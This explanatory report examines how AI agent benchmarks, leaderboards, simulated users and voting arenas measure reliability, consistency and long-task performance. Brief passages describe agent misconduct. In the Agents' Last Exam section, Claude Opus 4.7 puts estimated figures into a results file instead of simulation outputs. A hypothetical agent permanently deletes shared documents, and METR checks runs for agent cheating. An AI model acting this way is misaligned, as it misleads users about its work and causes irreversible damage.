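The result is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would score 0.16 over a very large number of runs. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance.

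This formula helps explain why consistency has improved slowly. As models improve, they start to sometimes pass tasks that they used to fail every time, which lowers their outcome consistency. For example, an agent that goes from a 10% to a 50% chance of success on every task becomes much more useful, but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even as its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. Users may therefore be getting more dependable successes than they did two years ago, despite the slow improvement in consistency.

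The study also used only two benchmarks, each with one harness. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The study is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency, but weaker evidence about how reliable current products are.

### How much scores change between reruns

When an agent's results on individual tasks vary between runs, its benchmark score can vary too. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran each unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified. A setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable token.

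Results can differ between runs at temperature zero because a server processes many people's requests together. The mix of requests changes the order in which its chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can decide a close choice between two tokens, and an agent that starts with a different command may then take different steps.

ShellBench shows similar variation. Koc and colleagues scored the first, second and third attempts separately for each combination of model and harness. The standard deviation of the three scores ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 points, even though each score covered 300 attempts. According to ClawBench's own audit, chance differences between runs account for 47.3% of the variance in its run scores.

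An evaluator who wants to show that a 60% agent is better than a 57% agent therefore needs a large number of tasks. If each agent attempts its own random set of tasks once, the usual formula for the number per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If two agents have success rates of 60% and 57%, a benchmark needs about 4,200 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference while limiting false alarms to 5%. That is more than eight times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

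Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this number. An unusually hard set of tasks then lowers both scores, so the luck of the selection largely cancels out. Only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help to tell them apart. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Two agents with unrelated results would differ on about 49% of tasks, so the comparison would again need 4,200 tasks. Real agents usually differ on fewer, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. In Liu and Han's experiment, switching the model changed a median of 26% of outcomes on hard tasks. At that rate, about 2,300 tasks would be enough. If the agents differed on only 13% of tasks, as two runs of the same agent did, about 1,100 would be enough.

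Measuring consistency requires repeating tasks, but repeats are only a partial substitute for new tasks when estimating average success. A second attempt at an old task adds as much information about the erratic agent's average as an attempt at a new task, but it adds none about the steady agent's, because the result never changes. GPT-6 Astra is in between. Its ShellBench results imply that three attempts at each of 100 tasks estimate its average about as precisely as one attempt at each of 133 tasks.

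Evaluators rarely repeat a benchmark many times because of the cost. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 with only one run for each combination of model and harness. The median GAIA run cost $140, and the most expensive cost $2,829.

Ndzomga proposes to save money by using only tasks that earlier agents passed in 30% to 70% of attempts, because a task that all agents pass or all agents fail doesn't help rank them. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. Evaluators could spend the savings on reruns. But the reduced set overstates how erratic an agent will seem in ordinary use, because it leaves out the easy tasks that agents nearly always complete.

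### Ties at the top of a leaderboard

Leaderboards usually give every entry its own rank, even when the differences in score are too small to justify it. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more entries were within 14 tasks of them.

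The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish any of them. The top two differed on 36 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed.

Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks on which two entries differ and checks whether one wins more of them than chance would explain. The test found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 entries. Neighbours typically differed on 61 tasks and were one task apart in total, whereas an entry would need a lead of about 17 tasks for the difference to be significant.

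The leaderboard can still distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but not first place from second. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 entries, the test separated 194, or 41 after a strict correction for making so many comparisons. Liu and colleagues could sort the entries into two or three broad tiers, depending on the correction. On the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, they could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

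The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so the tie is not between today's leading products. Likewise, if two current products score a point apart on 500 tasks but seem clearly different to a buyer who uses them, the buyer could still be right, because noise could hide a difference of several points.

### Users who can try again

People who can retry may care little about consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues largely agree. They think coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers review the output before using it. For brainstorming, an agent that produced the same ideas every time would be worse. But they ask for higher reliability where nobody checks the work before it takes effect, as when a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself.

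Retrying only helps users who can tell that an attempt has failed. On ShellBench, a user who recognised every success would get one from GPT-6 Astra within three attempts 75.1% of the time. A user who couldn't, and picked one of the three results at random, would get a success 62.5% of the time. A shopper with a $75 limit can see at once that an $82 bag is too expensive, but a manager who asked an agent to find the best quote in 300 emails might have to read most of them to check the answer.

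Users cannot yet trust an agent to check its own attempts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten agents in which generating several attempts did not reliably improve results, because the agents couldn't identify which attempt had solved the task.

Users could also use an agent's stated confidence to decide when to check or retry, but only if it is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is right on average, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at stating their average chance of success, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

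Failures also tend to recur. If GPT-6 Astra's chance of success were the same on every task, a retry after a failure would succeed 62.5% of the time. Its ShellBench results imply about 23%, because failures are often on tasks the agent can't do. Koc and colleagues estimate that each attempt cost $1.10 in tokens, and the user also has to wait for it.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from the perfect success rate that would make them perfectly consistent. They are replying to a related objection, that consistency will improve on its own as models do. Even an agent with a high average can be unreliable at a job that recurs often. With an average of 95%, its pass^10 could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on whether its failures are spread evenly over all tasks or confined to a few.

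### How much harm a failure does

Trying again doesn't help if the failed attempt has already done damage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, so they would get the same score on a benchmark that counts passes. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that engineers needed hours to reconstruct.

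Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If two agents each break a rule in 20% of tasks, the agent whose violations are all low-severity scores 0.95, and the one whose violations are all high-severity scores 0.80. These scores rank the agents correctly but understate the difference, since deleting a company's database is far more than four times as bad as misnaming a folder. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

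On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had similar average pass rates, at 58.8% and 58.7%. But GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Carbon in 15.8%, excluding attempts that failed every criterion, which may have produced no result at all. Among attempts that were otherwise correct, the figures were 4.2% and 13.8%.

These percentages count broken requirements, and Koc and colleagues caution that they do not measure harm. One task's criteria forbid recommending a duplicate payment to a freight company, which could cost someone money. Another task requires a plan that covers a child's school pickup, and an agent can fail that requirement just by not mentioning the pickup. The judge may also have been too strict. When people rechecked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had recorded.

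Severe failures are also easy to miss because they are rare. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and one failure in 50 costs its user $5,000 while the others cost $1 each. The average loss is about $20 per task, compared with 20 cents for an agent whose failures all cost $1. But the expensive failure happens in only 0.4% of tasks, so a benchmark of 100 tasks has a 67% chance of including none. Even if an agent completes 300 tasks without a severe failure, its true rate of severe failures could be as high as about 1%.

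## Long tasks and conversations

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still make one in most of its long tasks. Many benchmark tasks are short, so two agents with similar scores on them may seem quite different to someone who gives an agent a day's work or spends a week planning a trip with one.

### Four kinds of length

A task can be long because the agent takes many steps, a person would need many hours for it, the user and agent exchange many messages, or the work stops and resumes days later. A task can be long in some of these ways and short in others. For example, planning a holiday might take an agent only a few searches but involve 20 messages over two weeks.

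A task with many steps isn't always hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is different, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

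Common benchmarks cover the first two kinds of length better than the others. Even a code repair can take many steps, and one model in Liu and Han's experiments averaged 141 steps. The human times in the table come from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional projects.

| Benchmark | Human working time per task | Conversation with the user | Work resumed on another day |
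|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Minutes | No | No |
| SWE-bench | Minutes to hours | No | No |
| GDPval | Hours to days | No | No |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | No | No |
| τ-bench | Not given | Yes | No |

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then

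P = pⁿ

| Steps | 99% success per step | 98% success per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 81.8% | 66.8% | 15.0 points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.7 points |

A gap of five points on a benchmark of five-step tasks could easily be noise. But someone who gives both agents hundred-step tasks would see one finish nearly three times as many as the other. On extremely long tasks, the difference is hard to see again because both agents fail almost all of them.

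Real agents don't fit this model well, partly because they can recover from mistakes, as Claude often does. If an agent with 98% success per step repairs three-quarters of its mistakes, only 0.5% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and it finishes 61% of hundred-step tasks. An agent that makes half as many mistakes but never repairs them finishes only 37%, even though it would score higher on a test of single steps.

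Agents can also build on a mistake. An agent that picks the wrong supplier may then write to that supplier, book the freight and update the accounts. Under the formula, the task has already failed at the first mistake, so the later ones don't lower the score, but they leave the user with much more to undo.

Tasks also differ in ways that the formula ignores. METR estimated that GPT-5 had about an even chance of succeeding on tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. METR usually runs each task six times. If all tasks of roughly that length were equally risky, GPT-5 would pass all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the risk in a long task therefore depends on whether the agent can do that task at all.

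### Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues, led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark to test agents on work that takes professionals days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped develop it, submitting projects they had already completed, with the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to check it. Reviewers accepted each proposal or sent it back for revision, engineers turned it into a runnable task and tried it out, and a committee of experts checked the reference answer and the grading. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 tasks were still awaiting the final check when the paper appeared. Only 150 tasks are public, to limit leaks.

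The team wanted whole pieces of work whose results a program could check. It considered applying a colour filter to a video too narrow, and designing a role-playing game with monsters too open-ended. Reproducing an existing game was suitable because a program can compare the copy with the original. The resulting tasks take people a long time, but they leave out much of the open-ended work that also takes weeks.

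Code alone grades 93.2% of the publicly released task types. A language model helps with the others, mostly by answering narrow yes-or-no questions about images. Many graders first check a basic condition, such as whether a cutting tool would collide with the workpiece. A result that fails this check scores zero. Otherwise, it can earn partial credit.

In one task, the agent has to judge nine chest X-rays on which two readers have marked different areas. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a decision for every case but examined only a few of the images in detail, and it scored 0.333 out of 1. In another, it had to simulate the moulding of a plastic part and report the pressures and times. It filled in the results file but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from the simulation. An engineer who didn't know which figures were estimates might have to redo all the work, even though the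 score of 0.476 makes it look half done.

In the main results of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness did best, passing 24.0% of 152 public tasks. It passed 23.3% of the benchmark's 105 Linux tasks. The same system had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of shorter command-line tasks. Many Agents' Last Exam tasks also need specialist knowledge, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

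Pass rates barely distinguish the systems on the 38 hardest tasks. Twelve of the 16 main combinations of model and harness passed none of them, and the other four passed one each. The formula predicts this result for tasks far beyond every agent.

The agents worked for much less time than the experts had. Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reached that limit. With GPT-5.5, Codex took about 2.4 hours per task on average. ALE-Claw, a simple harness that the team wrote, took about 20 minutes, a difference that a user would certainly notice, but its pass rate of 23.0% was just one point lower.

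Scores have since risen. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 38.2% of 147 public tasks. Snorkel AI helped fund the project. The table shows the leading results in late November 2026 for a revised version with 122 tasks, from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score with partial credit | Average time per task |
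|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 77 minutes |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 87 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 39 minutes |

Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same pass rate, but Opus took almost three times as long. Each ran in its own company's harness, and server speed also affects the time. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by only three tasks. If two systems get different results on a fifth of the tasks, one needs a lead of about ten tasks for the difference to be statistically significant.

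Agents may fail at long tasks because small mistakes accumulate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supported this idea, observing that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The paper by Sun and colleagues also allows a rough test of it. They used language models to sort the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by main cause. The agent had chosen a wrong strategy in 30% of cases, lacked specialist knowledge in 25%, and stopped early or left out part of the work in 17%. Output in the wrong format accounted for 10%, and bugs in carrying out a sound plan for only 8%.

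Sun and colleagues conclude that missing domain knowledge is the main bottleneck, a stronger claim than their figure of 25% supports. The sorting is approximate, and a wrong strategy may begin with a small early mistake. Even so, the results suggest that many long tasks fail because of one bad decision about how to do the work, a problem that making each step slightly more accurate would not fix.

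### How long a task can be before agents fail

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish much faster. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, a model would have a 67% chance on a six-hour task and a 33% chance on a 24-hour one.

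METR has had few long tasks for estimating time horizons. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, the test could miss a twofold difference between two models' true horizons. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

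The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

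The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty in human completion times to the analysis. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The measure is therefore more useful for tracking progress than for choosing between two leading models.

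METR has tried to add harder tasks. A METR employee, replying to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, wrote that long tasks are hard to make even with enough money, and that models had partly mastered one new set while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. A model with a very long horizon on coding tasks could disappoint a person who asks it for work that requires judgment.

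### Conversations with simulated users

In a test with several turns, somebody has to answer the agent. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive, and they would not give the same answers each time. Designers therefore use a language model to simulate the user, such as the customer in τ-bench. They give the model a goal, some private facts and instructions on when to reveal them.

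*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) used simulated users to test how agents handle vague requests and follow-up questions. In one of the 2,620 problems, the user has heard about a big game coming up soon and asks when it is. The simulated user has the details (a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October) but gives them only if the agent asks. After the agent answers, the simulated user makes a second request based on the conversation so far, and then a third. An LLM judge decides whether the agent fully met each request.

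The table shows results for six of the nine models in the study.

| Model | First request | Second request | Third request | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |

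Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same on the first request but ten points apart on the third. A benchmark with only one request would not have shown this difference, but a user who kept talking might well have noticed it.

In these results, the independence assumption underestimates how often models complete whole conversations. If Claude Opus 4.8's results on the three requests were independent, it would have completed about 34% of the conversations. It completed 39.8%, and the other eight models also beat their predicted rates by about six to eight points. Gholami and colleagues suggest this is because some problems are easier throughout, or because an agent that finds the right tool early keeps benefiting from it.

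All nine models scored lower on the follow-up requests, but the length of the conversation may not have been the cause. The judge saw only the tool results from the current request, so it could wrongly reject an answer that relied on something the agent had looked up earlier. Follow-up requests may also have been harder for other reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models with the largest declines, often gave its answer as ordinary text without using the command that marks a request as finished.

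The benchmark has other limits. Language models wrote the requests and some of the tool results, and every conversation has exactly three requests, even if a real person would have stopped after one. The simulated user responds to the agent, so two agents given the same opening request can face different follow-ups. This is realistic, but an agent may do worse partly because its user asked for something harder.

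Ratings of conversation quality were a poor predictor of task success. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest on a rubric for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, but it met the second-fewest requests. Similarly, on the customer-service benchmark *T1-Bench*, the judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, but the agent passed three attempts in a row only 34% of the time. To pass, the agent must reproduce every tool call in a reference solution, and this strict rule may reject some conversations that would have satisfied a customer.

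The user's messages can also change the ranking. *XYEval* (2026) adds misleading user suggestions to tasks from existing benchmarks. On τ²-bench, four of the five models originally scored between 88.8% and 91.4%. With the misleading suggestions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.2% and the other three scored between 65.8% and 68.8%. People who know exactly what they need might find these four models about equally good, but someone who often guesses at the solution would probably be better off with Opus 4.8.

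### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users make some mistakes that real people probably wouldn't. Gholami and colleagues examined 1,272 messages from their simulated users and found some that asked for information the agent had just given or had just said it couldn't provide. The model that wrote the messages then reviewed them, flagged 43% as faulty and rewrote nearly all of those. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human judgment favoured the rewritten message 63% of the time, but usually favoured the original when it had been flagged as too wordy.

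The team also compared its simulated users with those in dialogues that people had written for an older benchmark, API-Bank. An LLM judge rated the realism of the simulated users at 0.77 out of 1 and the human-written ones at 0.58, or 0.61 without one-line items. Gholami and colleagues don't conclude that the simulated users are more humanlike than real people. The simulated conversations were longer and involved different assistants and tools. The simulated users also tended to be wordier and more cooperative, which the judge may have rewarded.

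The comparison gives more reason to doubt the judge than to trust the simulated users. The API-Bank dialogues are also scripts, so they don't show what live users do when an assistant misunderstands them. A stronger test would give the same tasks and agents to real people and simulated users, then check whether the agents rank in the same order with both groups.

In another comparison by the same team, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B received almost the same overall rating as simulated users, but 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained no specific name or other concrete detail, compared with 19% of Qwen3-32B's. Being good at asking questions would probably help an agent more with the vaguer user, so the choice of simulator could favour one agent over another.

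### Memory across sessions

People who return to an assistant expect it to remember what they have told it. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 214 everyday planning tasks. Each invented user has a history of 15 to 25 short exchanges that imply preferences, such as a liking for iced coffee. The agent has to make a plan that fits these preferences, carry it out with tools, and update it after each result.

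GPT-5.6 Terra followed the user's preferences in 79% of its first plans, and all its tool calls followed them in 86% of tasks. But all its plan updates followed them in only 34% of tasks, the best result of the 15 models. Grok 4.5 fell from 93% for tool calls to 9% for updates. If an agent books the right table but leaves the user's dietary needs out of its revised plan for the evening, the next booking may be wrong.

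Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an update has to meet four requirements, while a tool call only has to apply the relevant preferences correctly. Requiring every update in a task to pass also lowers the percentages. An agent that handled each of ten updates correctly 90% of the time would pass only 35% of tasks. But tool calls face a similar rule, so that rule alone can't explain why updates did so much worse. Lai and colleagues tried six methods for improving memory or personalisation, and none improved results in all three stages.

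PDEU-Bench tests whether agents remember preferences, but it doesn't test whether they notice when preferences change. A person who became vegetarian last month would want an assistant to give that fact more weight than a year of steak orders. The benchmark also supplies the history in advance and runs each task without a break, so it could not have revealed a fault like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning after an idle hour.

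T1-Bench comes closer to testing resumed work, with a memory module that keeps earlier conversations and tool results for later sessions. But the module is part of the benchmark's harness, and commercial assistants have different ones. A model's score on T1-Bench is therefore weak evidence of what a particular product will remember from one session to the next.

### Realism against repeatability

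Long tests are slow and expensive to repeat. According to Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, one pass through Agents' Last Exam with Claude Opus 5.5 took 183 hours of running time and cost $1,340, or about $9 per task. A pass with GPT-6 Astra cost $1,100. Sun and colleagues could afford repeated runs for only some of the systems in their paper. METR usually runs each task six times and needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

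With 122 tasks, a pass rate near 45% has a margin of error of about nine points. The margin for ToolTurns, with 2,620 conversations per model, is about two points. ToolTurns gets this precision by using language models in place of the people and some of the tools. Its results are more repeatable, but users have less reason to think the results apply to them.

A small realistic test can still be a better guide than a large set of short exercises. Suppose that agent A is eight points better than agent B at the long jobs a company needs but two points worse at short exercises, and that the agents' results differ on a quarter of the tasks in each test. An evaluator who used 2,000 short exercises would choose B about 96% of the time, while one who used only 120 long jobs would choose A about 96% of the time. If A were only two points better at the long jobs, the second evaluator would choose it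 just 67% of the time. The company would then have little evidence for either agent, but it would also lose less by choosing the wrong one.

Partial credit can provide more information from each expensive run. On the 38 hardest tasks in the original Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI both had a pass rate of zero, but their average scores were 11.2% and 0.9%. Developers can use these scores to see which system is closer to completing the tasks. The value of partial work to users depends on whether they can finish the job from where the agent stopped. A user may save an afternoon by starting from a half-edited video, but may lose as much time to a report that mixes real and invented measurements.

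## User votes, live experiments and controlled trials

Simulated users and LLM judges can misjudge what people want, so an evaluator may measure real users instead. People can vote for the better of two systems, a company can change its product for some customers and watch what they do, or researchers can time people at work with and without AI. These methods capture qualities that most graders ignore, such as whether someone finds an answer clear, but they also have weaknesses.

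### How votes become ratings

On a preference arena, a user types a request, two models answer side by side, and the user votes before seeing the models' names. The best-known arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arenas therefore usually fit Bradley-Terry strengths, as Gârbacea and colleagues did, and convert them to ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

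P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a 50-point lead for A, the exponent is −0.125, and 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75. A should therefore win 1/1.75, or about 57%, of the votes between the two. With a 400-point lead, A's odds are ten to one, so it should win about 91% of the votes.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A beats B two to one (a lead of 120 points) and B beats C three to one (191 points), A should beat C six to one (311 points). This lets an arena rank hundreds of models without many votes on every pair, but the ranking depends on how the arena distributes votes among them. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons.

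A 50-point rating lead for model A over model B can come from very different groups of users. Every user might slightly prefer A and pick it 57% of the time, or 57% of users might always prefer A while the other 43% always prefer B. In the second case, the ranking is wrong for nearly half of users. The lead is also easy to miss in a small sample, since detecting it reliably takes about 380 direct votes between the two models.

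### What sways a vote

The look of an answer affects votes as well as its content. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They added differences in style to the difference in ratings, so that R_A − R_B in the formula became

R_A − R_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ might be how much more bold text A's answer contains than B's, and g₁ is how many rating points each unit of that difference is worth.

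With 13 features in the statistical model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. That equals 18 rating points, or a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. More varied vocabulary was associated with a gain of 27 points, and greater length with 14. These effects are small in a single vote, but a model that uses a lot of formatting benefits in nearly every contest. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and GPT-OSS-120B fell 48.

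The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer than the raw one. An answer may be long because it is complete, and comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. The adjusted one is probably more useful to people who always tell an assistant how to format its answers, and the raw one to people who accept the default style.

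Even accounting for the models and all these features, the researchers' formula matched only 64% of the votes used to fit it. The rest must depend on the particular answers, users' tastes and chance, including careless voting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the same French arena, warns that some users may not read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena, run briefly at a research conference and online, that counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

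The position of an answer can also affect votes. On Compar:IA, the left-hand model won 49.9% of decisive votes, so position made no difference. But Arena found an advantage for the left-hand answer when it began turning some ordinary chats into two-model contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models also did better when the earlier answers in the chat came from a model made by the same company. Arena now corrects for both effects.

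Voters can also miss factual errors. In July 2026, Arena reported an audit in which AI search agents checked more than two million claims from models' answers. In ordinary text chats, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share may be lower, but voters would still see false claims often.

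Models' accuracy in this audit was only weakly related to their popularity. Users generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. One reason is that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win votes while adding errors. Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights votes at 75% and accuracy at 25%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a similar problem with clinical questions, where the preferred answers were longer and tended to score worse on safety.

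### Choosing which version to enter

A developer can raise its rating without improving the model that customers get. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests from data up to April 2025. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

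If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the highest score may belong to one that voters prefer, but customers benefit only if the company releases that version.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the arena that was customised for human preference and differed from the public version. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the arena's organisers said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They promised to add the public version and changed their policies.

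Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from arena prompts. They call this overfitting to the arena, though some of the gain could carry over to similar questions asked elsewhere. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment.

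### Votes on agents' work

Voting on an agent's work takes more effort than voting on a chat answer, because the result may be a set of files or a long report. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) invited people to submit their own data and questions. Two models in the same harness each produced a full analysis, and the user chose one without knowing which model had made it. Each analysis took 12 minutes and ran to 13 pages on average.

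Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with a rating of 1,858, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,725. Under the rating formula, a lead of that size means Claude Opus 5 would win about 68% of direct contests between the two. Users gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes. The most common reason was that an analysis was more complete (61%), followed by accuracy (48%) and better charts (32%). Among the votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first.

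Charts seem to have influenced users more than they influenced LLM judges. In a sample of 500 pairs, users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while three judges did so 57% of the time on average. In 37 of the pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of these. This suggests that good charts can offset statistical faults that many users won't notice, but it doesn't show that users prefer wrong answers, because 15 of 37 is consistent with an even split and the judges decided which report counted as more correct.

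Users also seemed more patient in their votes than in their behaviour. The slower analysis won 69% of contests, and only 11% of the explained votes cited speed. But of the users who gave up on a slow run after the other run had finished, 81% did so within ten minutes. The votes came only from completed comparisons, so they understate how much waiting deters users.

A vote for the better of two results also doesn't mean that either was good. *BrowserArena* (2025), which ranks web-browsing agents by votes, ignored votes that called both results bad, in order to measure partial progress. *RSI Arena* counted such votes, and they made up 10% of the total.

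*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes an arena for agents that operate a whole desktop. Two agents would work on the same task at the same time in identical virtual machines, and a judge would watch replays of both before voting. Three people would judge a random sample of the tasks, to measure how often voters agree. The paper illustrates the design with invented numbers and reports no results.

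### One vote and a month of use

A voter usually judges an answer before acting on it. Someone might vote before the hiking bag they asked for arrives, or before a colleague finds any mistakes in the sales analysis they requested. In the data-analysis arena, users cast an average of 2.6 votes each, too few to learn what any one model tends to get wrong.

A single vote is also unlikely to reveal a rare fault like the 2025 misrouting of requests to Claude, and it does not measure consistency, memory between sessions or how the agent responds to correction.

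First impressions may fade as a conversation continues. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, bold text had a much weaker link with votes after several turns than after one, while the link with varied vocabulary hardly changed. But users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have come from different people or involved different questions.

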